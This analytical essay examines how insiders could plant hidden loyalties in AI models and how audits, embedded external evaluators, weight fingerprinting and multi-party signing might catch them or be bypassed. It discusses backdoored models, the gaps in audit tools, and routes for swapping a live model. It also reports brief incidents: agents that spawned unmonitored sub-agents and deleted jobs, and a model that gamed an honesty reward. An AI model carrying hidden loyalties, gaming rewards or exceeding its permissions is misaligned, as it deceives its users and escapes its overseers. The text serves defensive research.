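Nobody in this account wanted a sycophantic model. The people running the automated evaluations lacked the right test, while the expert testers sensed a problem but had no power to stop the launch. If someone on a training team had made the model sycophantic on purpose, that person would have needed no help from either group.

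A hidden loyalty could be harder to spot than sycophancy, which affected so many conversations that it was obvious within a weekend. An A/B test would be close to useless for detecting a loyalty that only affects which supplier the model recommends, because customers may well give a thumbs-up to a confident recommendation for the wrong supplier.

An executive to whom the model was secretly loyal could also dismiss a tester's doubts as subjective, as honest managers did when they approved this launch, and the two decisions would look identical from outside. A developer could make this harder by recording every concern that testers raise and requiring anyone who overrules one to sign a written explanation. Giving expert testers a veto would be a stronger safeguard, but a company that releases updates every few months may find that too many stall over matters of taste.

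A less contentious improvement would be to run at least one test for every behaviour the published specification rules out. Evaluators would then have tested for sycophancy, and under the Model Spec's rule about revenue they would also test for favouritism towards the developer.

### How often auditors find a hidden goal

Researchers have tested alignment audits with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to find it. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would overrate, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

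Teams in this sort of game have different levels of access, and their choice of method matters a lot. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools for examining a model's internals could recover the hidden objective, whereas asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. The fourth team had every reason to succeed and still failed, so a clean audit doesn't prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, and missing one doesn't prove that the auditor was complicit.

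A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which it does not readily disclose. One is a hidden loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

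The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue outside the chat format. The continuations might include information that the target's replies as an assistant would leave out.

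These figures could be too high or too low for a real audit. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an evaluator who reported ten possible loyalties to a launch committee, nine of them wrong, might not persuade anyone. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model and its investigations were short, so a frontier model with more time would probably find more.

The success rate across all tools also varied widely with how the researchers had trained the target model, from 51% down to 22%. If some models are much harder to audit than others, repeating the same audit on a hard one will usually fail again. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many types of model, since nobody knows which type a future frontier model would resemble.

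Some of the agent's failures show how an honest evaluator can have the evidence and still miss the problem. One target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, a tool showed that the model was paying attention to the format of programming contests, a strong clue that it cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In about two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it.

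The agent also discovered the favouritism in the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Ordinary chat had rarely revealed it. The agent used a tool that makes a model write the user's side of a conversation, and the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

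Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, report a slightly higher score on the same 56 models. They first made hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes these models describe their own behaviour when asked. The add-on can often draw an accurate description from a model it was not trained on. An agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best method, but the 58% reported in *AuditBench* is only one point lower than their result.

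The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, so the agent did not always recognise the evidence available to it. On a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 odd behaviours, compared with two when the model answered without it, but its descriptions never included the objective behind them. An auditor might likewise learn that a model praises one supplier and criticises another without learning that both habits serve the same owner.

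It also raises false alarms. It mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers about two models that were deliberately underperforming, and in 16% of its answers about models that weren't. A difference like that is enough to justify a closer look, but not to accuse anyone.

To use this method, an auditor needs access to the model's weights and to a copy from before the suspect training. When the earlier copy already had the behaviours, the add-on still picked them up, but the rate fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A developer should therefore preserve an early checkpoint that the post-training staff can't change. In tests on another family of models, the method worked better on larger ones, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than any of the models tested.

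Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a different way of reading a model's internals. The method turns internal activity into text, which could reveal information the model has but leaves out of its answers. Anthropic tested it in an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. It also used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model.

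Lamerton and Roger found that narrow loyalties planted in small open models have passed tests of the models' outward behaviour, but were easier to detect in the training data. An AI monitor rated random samples of 100 conversations from three data mixes, in which between 3% and 12.5% of the conversations were planted. Nine of the 15 conversations it rated most concerning were planted. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this check, so a developer would want to examine both the data and the model. But the result is a strong reason to give evaluators access to the training data, because a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation.

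The models with planted goals in these studies were all smaller than today's frontier models. Their hidden behaviours came from narrow additional training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops more diffusely. No one knows how well the same methods would find a broad loyalty in a leading company's newest model.

### Testing for loyalty to named people

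Banerjee thinks auditors can narrow down whom a model might secretly serve, an advantage they mostly lack in these experiments. A misaligned model could have almost any goal, but a hidden loyalty always has a principal, and relatively few people are both able to arrange one and dangerous enough to worry about. Auditors could therefore test for loyalty to each of these people by name, using realistic situations in which a loyal model would have to act.

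The method would be worth having even if it worked only occasionally. An auditor who finds a loyalty and traces it to an employee can get that person fired and kept out of every other lab, so each plotter may get only one attempt. Banerjee admits that this is less true of states, which are hard to prosecute and can send someone else.

The experimental support is mixed. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, auditors did better once they knew the principal, but they still missed the loyalty most of the time. The trouble is that a narrow loyalty has a principal and a set of circumstances in which it activates, and knowing the name doesn't supply the circumstances. An auditor who searches for both has to try every combination:

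number of tests = principals × situations × conversations per combination

Lamerton and Roger ran 20 conversations for each combination and concluded that searching even a moderately broad range this way would take too much computing power. Whether it is too much depends on the auditor's resources. An audit covering the 25 or so principals on Banerjee's short list, with 50 situations (a number chosen for illustration) and 20 conversations each, would need about 25,000 conversations. Anthropic's automated monitors already flag about four times as many transcripts in a week, so a frontier company could run an audit of that size. The longest version of the list, 2,000 people including technical insiders, would require two million conversations, a much more serious demand on computing power.

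False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than cost. The short list produces 1,250 combinations of principal and situation, and the long one 100,000. If 1% of them looked suspicious by chance, investigators would have about 12 false leads from the short list and 1,000 from the long one. Lamerton and Roger did find that some models with no planted loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

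Auditors can reduce the problem by swapping names. If a model treats one politician much better than similar politicians in otherwise identical conversations, the difference is harder to explain away. When Lamerton and Roger compared the real principal with four other politicians, the principal stood out on three of their four measures. But their auditors already knew both the principal and the circumstances. The test worked well for confirming a suspicion, but it is not yet good evidence that auditors could find an unsuspected principal by working through a list of names.

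Banerjee's list is also designed for catastrophic cases. It contains heads of government, officials and AI executives, but would leave out a supplier's owner who wants more orders. A developer could add its investors, largest customers and data vendors, but no list could cover everyone who might profit from a biased recommendation. So the reply is fairly convincing for the broad loyalties that Banerjee worries about most, and much less convincing for ordinary commercial fraud.

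Outsiders can also do name testing, which helps a developer worried about complicit evaluators. It needs only prompts and answers, so a customer, a journalist or a rival laboratory can run the same tests on a released model, even if a plotter has recruited the developer's whole evaluation team.

### Why evaluators should be independent of the training teams

Separating evaluation from training can raise the minimum number of conspirators from one to two, but only if the audit is good enough to be worth corrupting. A plotter who expects the evaluators to find the loyalty 58% of the time has a strong motive to recruit one of them, while one who expects a 2% chance will probably accept the risk. Better audits therefore make complicity more necessary, and a developer that improves them should expect more pressure on the people who run them.

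Independence helps honest staff as well. Engineers who have spent months on a model want to release it, and may interpret ambiguous results in its favor. An evaluator who answers to the head of training might hesitate to ask for a delay. The evaluators' managers should be able to take a concern to someone who has no stake in the launch date.

Outside evaluators are more independent still, but they have usually known less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Staff may have been using the model long before then, and the model's safety depends partly on company procedures that outsiders can't learn about by talking to it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo argues that testing only the final checkpoint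 could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a loyalty that affects only an internal model.

### The assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in

Both companies began to give outsiders deeper access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Its requirements for evaluators include expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and independence from the company, so they shouldn't own its shares.

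According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. It compares the METR staff to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks, which is generous because a bank can't choose its regulator. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

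OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, whether OpenAI's evaluations can elicit this behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal post-training alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

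| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of an internal risk assessor | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Scope | The company's models, safety practices and risk management | Separate projects, such as Apollo's on subversion and Transluce's on the quality of evaluations |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
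| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Openness about limits | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's programme has more assessors but narrower access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge. The difference would matter in a search for a hidden loyalty, because an investigator with broad access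 can follow a suspicion from a transcript to the dataset behind it, while one with a fixed scope may have to ask permission.

A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, reports that OpenAI's assessors can consult internal models, source code and training data. If so, they could search the data and inspect the models' internals, two approaches that have done well in experiments. It is less clear which assessor can see which material, so an auditor relying on their reports should ask.

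Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment of AI-driven research that METR published in November. That is much broader than the categories of redaction Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic said it redacted extensively to protect secrets that could help other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

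Redaction would be a more serious problem if the model were secretly loyal to the person deciding what to remove. An executive in that position could call an incriminating dataset a trade secret. METR's right to say that a redaction looks unjustified is therefore valuable, because it lets METR warn the public without revealing what was removed. Ideally, the company would also give the unredacted report to directors who don't answer to the chief executive.

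Neither of the two OpenAI projects described here is a search for a planted loyalty. Apollo's would be more likely than the other to find one if the loyal model tried to influence its successors' training. A model that merely recommended its owner's products wouldn't be subverting any controls, so Apollo's team might have no reason to look at those conversations. Adding a check for planted loyalties would take little extra work, because the assessors are already on site.

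Outside assessors' silence is also harder to buy, since they work for someone else and there are several of them, so a plotter would find it easier to wait until they left. Transluce's review lasts six weeks and Apollo's pilot four months. If a company updates a model several times a year, temporary assessors would see only some of the versions customers use.

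## Whether release and infrastructure staff could be bypassed

Evaluators protect customers only if the model they tested is the one customers use. That depends on staff who neither train nor test models. Release engineers put new versions into service, infrastructure administrators run the storage and the machines, and security staff decide which accounts can access both. A plotter might recruit one of these people, rely on them to release a disloyal model unknowingly, or bypass them.

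### From checkpoint to live service

The job titles in this table are mostly inference, because developers rarely disclose who can carry out each step.

| Step | What happens | Who probably controls it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The developer saves the weights where its serving machines can load them | Infrastructure administrators | Anthropic documents a second employee's approval for access |
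| Signing | Staff vouch for a digital fingerprint of the files | Release engineers or security staff | Documented at NVIDIA for downloadable models; unknown for leading closed models |
| Approval | Senior staff decide to release the model | Executives and safety committees | Documented at several companies |
| Rollout | A few users get the model, then everyone | Release engineers | Process documented at OpenAI; permissions unknown |
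| System prompt | Staff write or edit the standing instructions | Product or release staff | xAI documents a review process and two failures of it |
| Monitoring | Automated alerts and users' reports reveal problems | Security staff and researchers | Documented at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Rollback | Staff restore an earlier version | Release engineers | Process documented at OpenAI; permissions unknown |

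Infrastructure administrators probably have the most power to act alone. A release engineer chooses among stored checkpoints, so someone else would have to make an altered one first. An administrator may be able to change the stored files, and the release engineer could then unknowingly deploy the altered model. Security staff may be unable to choose or change a checkpoint themselves, but they can give others permission to do so, and they keep the logs an investigator would need.

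A model is also released in several places at once. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its models for national security work ran on Amazon's classified clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor how people used them. An auditor who checked only the developer's own servers would miss the copies on other companies' clouds, and it is unknown how many of a cloud company's employees could change the weights there.

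### Promotion as the bottleneck

Banerjee argued in an October 2025 essay that many researchers at an AI company can train a private copy of a model, but an altered copy doesn't affect anyone else unless it becomes the main model that colleagues or customers use. On this view, training a disloyal model could be the easy part, and a plot would most likely fail when someone tried to promote that copy to the main model.

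Banerjee considered two broad approaches a plotter could take, interfering with the stored weights or persuading the people who approve new models. Both seemed difficult and likely to be discovered. Persuasion seemed easier, but the approvers would want a model at least roughly as good as the current one at almost everything, and better at something. The plotter would therefore have to produce a real advance as well as a hidden loyalty. If Banerjee is right, a successful research lead is a more plausible lone plotter than an administrator who has never trained a frontier model.

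Changing the main model is expensive, so a company is unlikely to adopt one team's version without broad agreement. Banerjee suggested requiring such agreement as a safeguard. The developer would combine each team's best methods in a single post-training process rather than promote any one team's model whole. Alignment, security and product staff would then each have to sign off, and a tamper-proof record would show who proposed, reviewed and authorised the model, with their reasons and the test results. Outsiders would periodically re-examine past releases.

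Combining the teams' work would stop a plotter from training a complete model in private and presenting it as finished. But the people who run the combined process would still make the final decisions about the data and settings. The joint sign-off would add little protection if all three departments read the same summary of test scores.

A model can also influence the product without anyone promoting it. Anthropic's February inventory lists internal models that produce training data or score outputs for reinforcement learning. A developer that relies mainly on promotion approval to stop plots should apply the same approval rules to any model that writes or grades training material.

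### The worry that someone could replace a live model

Davidson is less confident that promotion would stop anyone. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Davidson suspects that frontier companies audit their finished models but do not reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. At such a company, this would probably be the easiest way to deploy a disloyal model, because the replacement would never have faced an alignment audit. Davidson calls this purely an information security problem, which better auditing research can't fix.

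This is only a suspicion. The note presents no evidence about any company's systems, and Forethought published it as rough work that it was less confident in than usual. Banerjee's belief that tampering would be hard was also an outsider's estimate. In their later joint paper, Banerjee and Aarne also worried about replacement, but they gave direct edits to a model's weights lower priority because crude edits tend to leave obvious traces.

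Which staff a plotter could do without depends on whether Davidson is right. If the checkpoint that the company approves already contains the loyalty, no release or infrastructure staff need to be conspirators, because the release staff will deploy it as part of their ordinary work without having to know about the loyalty. If someone replaces the model after approval, the plotter can do without the evaluators and approvers, because they never see the version customers get. But someone then has to use an account that can change the live service, either their own or a stolen one, so this route may need only one conspirator among the release and infrastructure staff.

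If a developer can't rule out that someone replaced the model it audited, it could double the length of its alignment audits and still have no assurance about the model in use.

### Security built to stop theft

Most published work on securing weights is about theft. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) from RAND, an American research organisation. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title that describes its concern as protecting weights from theft and misuse.

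Companies adopted much the same aim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to secure model weights in 11 companies' policies. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described their purpose as keeping weights from being "illicitly obtained".

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping it unaltered). A library that searches bags at the exit will catch someone stealing a book, but not someone replacing a page. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received far too little attention in AI, partly because it has no framework comparable to RAND's.

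The difference shows up in the ten controls that Anthropic listed in February and again in its April risk assessment. The last column is inferred from the company's short descriptions.

| Controls | Against theft | Against alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data; a block on storing weights outside the company's perimeter | Slow or stop a copy from leaving | Little help, since the weights stay inside |
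| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Stops one person from acting alone | Equally useful if it covers changing weights as well as reading them, which is unknown |
| Hardware security keys, approved devices, approved network locations and hourly re-authentication | Make stolen credentials harder to use | Equally useful, but not against the account's real owner |
| Approved software only; separate networks | Limit what an intruder can run and reach | Equally useful |
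| Central logs with automated alerts | Can reveal a theft | Can reveal a change, if the alerts cover stored weights |

None of the ten controls checks that the weights in service match the ones Anthropic approved. Anthropic may still have such a check, because it calls these only its most notable controls and redacted some details. It published another risk report with the same list in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

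The reports are clearer about whom the controls are not designed to stop. Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because that definition has little to do with skill, it probably covers many of the release engineers and administrators relevant here. Anthropic says that no frontier developer meets the higher standard.

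Anthropic has disclosed some progress since Davidson's note. In its April assessment, it said that humans review most of the important code used for model development and infrastructure. A Claude model also checks whether proposed changes do what they are supposed to do. Where appropriate, automated tests check that new infrastructure code hasn't broken a security rule, such as a ban on traffic between two machines. In August, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and that internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating. The reduction means fewer people could replace a model alone, although Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts before or after.

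Anthropic's stated ambitions go further. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap says the company's security should prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models, so alteration is now an explicit concern. Its 2026 safety policy also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders as senior as the chief executive. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, notes this with approval. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy recommends its standard, RAND's fourth security level, for the industry, and that Anthropic has not committed to reaching it alone.

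One incident in the August report suggests that a skilled insider might not leave much evidence. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent launched others, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the company learned about the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. A secretly substituted model that worked normally would give colleagues much less reason to investigate than the deleted jobs did.

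### Checking that the right weights are running

A developer can connect the model that evaluators tested to the one in service with a chain of fairly standard security measures. Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the parts, which fit together like this:

1. When training ends, software runs the weight files through a hash function, which turns them into a short string called a hash, or fingerprint. Changing one number in the weights gives a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the chance that an altered file would happen to match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.
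2. Evaluators record the fingerprint of the checkpoint they tested, which ties their results to one exact set of weights.
3. Approvers sign the fingerprint with private digital keys. Anyone who has the matching public keys can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.
4. The serving system loads the weights only if enough of the right people have signed. This is multi-party authorization.
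5. While the model is running, a separate system periodically recomputes the fingerprint of the weights in use. Ideally it does this through a channel that the hardware enforces, so that someone who controls the software can't fake the answer.

Part of this is already routine for models that anyone can download. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its catalogue, using an open standard, so customers can confirm a model's origin and authenticity. Customers of ChatGPT or Claude can't do this because they never receive the weights, so someone inside the company or an outside assessor with access has to check. A cloud company that hosts the model could also keep its own copy of the approved fingerprint and refuse to run any model that doesn't match it, which would put the check outside the control of the developer's staff.

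A matching fingerprint proves that the model in use is the one the company approved, but evaluators still have to check the approved model for hidden loyalties.

The weights are also only part of the product. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, so they would have the same fingerprint, but Anthropic gives Fable 5 broader safeguards. Developers often compress a model before serving it, which legitimately changes the fingerprint. The signed record should therefore cover the compressed version, the system prompt, the safeguards and the serving settings, and evaluators should test them together.

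Serving settings can stay wrong for months. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran the service for its human feedback vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people used it, in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse, and nobody has suggested that the error was deliberate. Checking the model's weights would not have revealed the error, but a daily comparison between approved and actual settings could have caught it on the first day.

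Fingerprints are much less useful during training, because the weights change with every update and there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping provenance records. For each update, the developer might store the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random numbers used. An auditor could then find when something unexpected entered the model.

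Storage is a serious obstacle to saving the weights after every update. As an illustration, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 10,000 updates would require 20,000 terabytes for one training run. An auditor who repeats a run and gets different weights also can't tell whether someone interfered, because even runs with the same data and settings can end slightly differently. A compromise that needs less storage would be to save occasional checkpoints and keep a complete record of the data and settings between them.

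All these measures shift power to whoever manages the keys, keeps the list of approved fingerprints or can turn the check off. An administrator who can add a fingerprint to the list doesn't need to break the cryptography, and neither does an executive who can override the process in an emergency. A developer will sometimes need an emergency procedure, since a faulty model could harm users while staff wait for five signatures. The procedure could let one person restore a version the company has already approved, but still require several people to introduce a new one.

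### Unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt

xAI has had two public failures at this stage, both involving the system prompt of its chatbot Grok and not the model's weights.

In February 2025, users on X found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

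Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. The Decoder (2025) reported that it passed review unnoticed before a larger update went live. If so, the change did go through review, and the reviewers unwittingly approved it because they didn't notice the line that mattered.

The second failure came early on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which had "circumvented" its review process. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company reversed the change and promised further checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub,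 where the public can review each change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

Both explanations come from xAI, which had an obvious reason to blame a disobedient employee rather than instructions from above. The February change would have benefited the company's owner, so an auditor would want to know who requested it as well as who made it. If the February account is accurate, one employee could change how a live product treated the company's owner without help from anyone who trains or evaluates the model. The May statement doesn't establish how many people took part.

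The two failures call for different remedies. A system that blocks unreviewed changes would have prevented the May failure if nobody could bypass it. It would not have prevented the February failure, because reviewers had the chance to reject that change. To catch a change like that, a company needs to review prompt changes separately from larger updates and make someone explain the purpose of each new line. An automated reviewer like Anthropic's, which compares a change's stated purpose with its effect, might also have flagged an instruction to protect Musk inside a routine update.

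### Why altered weights are harder to find than an altered prompt

Staff and users uncovered both Grok changes quickly because a prompt is ordinary text. Anyone who can read it can see an instruction to ignore certain sources, and can find newly added sentences by comparing it with the previous version. A published history lets outsiders make the same comparison, though they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

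Comparing two sets of weights is far less informative. Even a short round of legitimate training may slightly change a large share of a model's weights, and none of them is labeled with what it does. A fingerprint shows that the weights differ, but an investigator then has to work out what the difference means with the imperfect tools of an alignment audit. The prompt can still matter in such an investigation because its wording could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so reviewers should question any text in a prompt that seems to serve no purpose.

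Removing the problem is harder as well. Staff can delete a sentence from a prompt in minutes, but undoing a change in the weights usually means going back to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff could see roughly when the behaviour had started, so they resumed from a checkpoint from before then and changed the training environments.

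Investigators might not know when a hidden loyalty began, so they would have to test stored checkpoints to find the last one without it. If the test were reliable and the loyalty had persisted once it appeared, they could halve the range with each test and search 1,000 checkpoints in about ten tests. If the test detected the loyalty only half the time, one clean result would be weak evidence, and they would need to repeat the test at every step of the search before trusting any checkpoint enough to put it back into service.

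## How a developer's controls change the minimum set of roles

The roles a hidden loyalty requires depend on the controls a company has in force. An administrator who can replace a live model may need no help from the people who train or test it. If the company blocks such replacements, the plot has to start with someone who can influence the official training run.

### Three levels of control

In the January 2026 Forethought note, Davidson describes three levels of protection. At the lowest level, a company runs alignment audits on its finished models. At the middle level, it also prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. At the highest level, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Davidson suspects frontier companies are at the lowest level.

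Davidson devised the levels to plan research and did not use them to count conspirators, so the entries in this table are inferred. Each row is based on the route that would probably be easiest for an employee. "Must cooperate" means at least one person in the role knowingly takes part.

| Controls in force | Data vendors and annotators | Training teams | Evaluators and red teams | Release and infrastructure staff | Fewest knowing participants |
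|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits only | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Must cooperate | 1 |
| Audits and protection against replacement | Not needed | Must cooperate | Must fail to notice | Must fail to notice | 1 |
| Both, plus tamper-proof records of all training data | Not needed | Must cooperate | Must fail to notice, even with the data | Must fail to notice | 1, or 2 if a reviewer would recognise the planted data |

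The numbers are illustrations and rest on several assumptions:

- The plotter uses their own account, and the controls work as described.
- With audits only, the administrator can train an altered copy, perhaps with the help of AI agents. Otherwise the plot needs a second person, unless changing the prompt is enough.
- At the other two levels, one engineer can change the training data without a colleague's agreement.
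- Only one person reviews any given batch of data.

The last column hardly changes because none of Davidson's levels includes a rule that two people must act together. Better controls mostly change which employee could carry out the plot and how many colleagues would have to miss it. This still helps, since evaluators can't catch a hidden loyalty in a model they never see. But a company could go from the lowest level to the highest and still have an engineer who could plant a loyalty alone.

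A role is necessary only if every known route uses it, but the table shows only one route per level. When audits are the only control, a training engineer could also plant a loyalty and let honest colleagues release the model. No role has to cooperate in both routes. Only release and infrastructure staff do work that both routes need, and they replace the model in one and unknowingly deploy it in the other.

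Once the company blocks replacement, every known route goes through training, evaluation and release, so all three roles become necessary. Even then, the training team does not have to include a conspirator, because a vendor's employee could tamper with a delivery that the team uses in good faith. If the company checked deliveries well enough to prevent this, every remaining known route would require a knowing participant on the training team.

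The same three roles are still necessary when a developer keeps data records, but fewer people could act. Without records, an administrator might add data that the training team never chose. Records would make that data stand out, so a plotter would need the authority to add data, and the addition would be recorded.

### What data records would involve

Davidson expects the middle level to be insufficient eventually, and would accept it only while a company builds its data records. In January he thought behavioural tests could probably catch a hidden loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's later results make that look too optimistic for narrow loyalties, and are one reason to want data records.

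Banerjee and Aarne list measures that would provide most of such a record. The company would store copies of its datasets in several places, in a form that nobody can edit once written. It would log every filter and transformation applied to the data, and more than one person would have to approve any modification. Software would regularly recompute the data's fingerprints to check whether the data had changed.

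The filters that remove bad data need protection too, because someone could weaken a filter without touching the records. Banerjee and Aarne suggest adding known bad samples to test whether the filters still catch them. They also suggest dividing the filters among teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They concede that this division slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who do understand the whole system. An auditor should find out who those people are, because a plotter would gain most from recruiting one of them.

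Even a complete record wouldn't guarantee that anyone noticed a problem. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out tampered data even though it had information about what to look for. In such a case, the record would be most useful later, to help investigators find out who had added the data.

A record of the training data could also miss a change to a grader. Google accidentally penalized written reasoning because of a fault in what its scoring process could read, and a perfect copy of the training data might not have revealed that fault. Davidson and colleagues wanted auditors to have the code that trains the model and generates its data, and the full history of changes to that code. A developer should also keep a full history of changes to its graders and reward settings.

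Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have these records by the time hidden loyalties could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. Companies that build superhuman AI within the next few years are the most likely to be stuck at the middle level. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves little time. A company also can't create a trustworthy record of data it has already used, so every training run before the record-keeping system exists remains a gap.

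### A rule that two teams must sign

Suppose a company that only audits its models adds one rule. The serving system will load new weights only after someone from the alignment team and someone from the security team have both signed the checkpoint. The two teams have separate managers.

Before the rule, an administrator could replace the live model alone, so the route was {administrator}. Honest approvers would refuse to sign for an untested model, so the route is now {administrator, alignment approver, security approver}. The plot now needs three knowing participants instead of one, or two if one of the approvers can also carry out the technical step. If the rule covers prompts as well as weights, it in effect moves the company to Davidson's middle level.

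The same two-signature rule is much less effective against an engineer who plants the loyalty during the official training run. The approvers receive a model that has done well in the evaluators' tests, and they sign it in good faith, so the engineer doesn't need an accomplice.

The approvers could still catch the loyalty if each team ran its own checks, but not if both teams relied on the evaluation that had already missed it.

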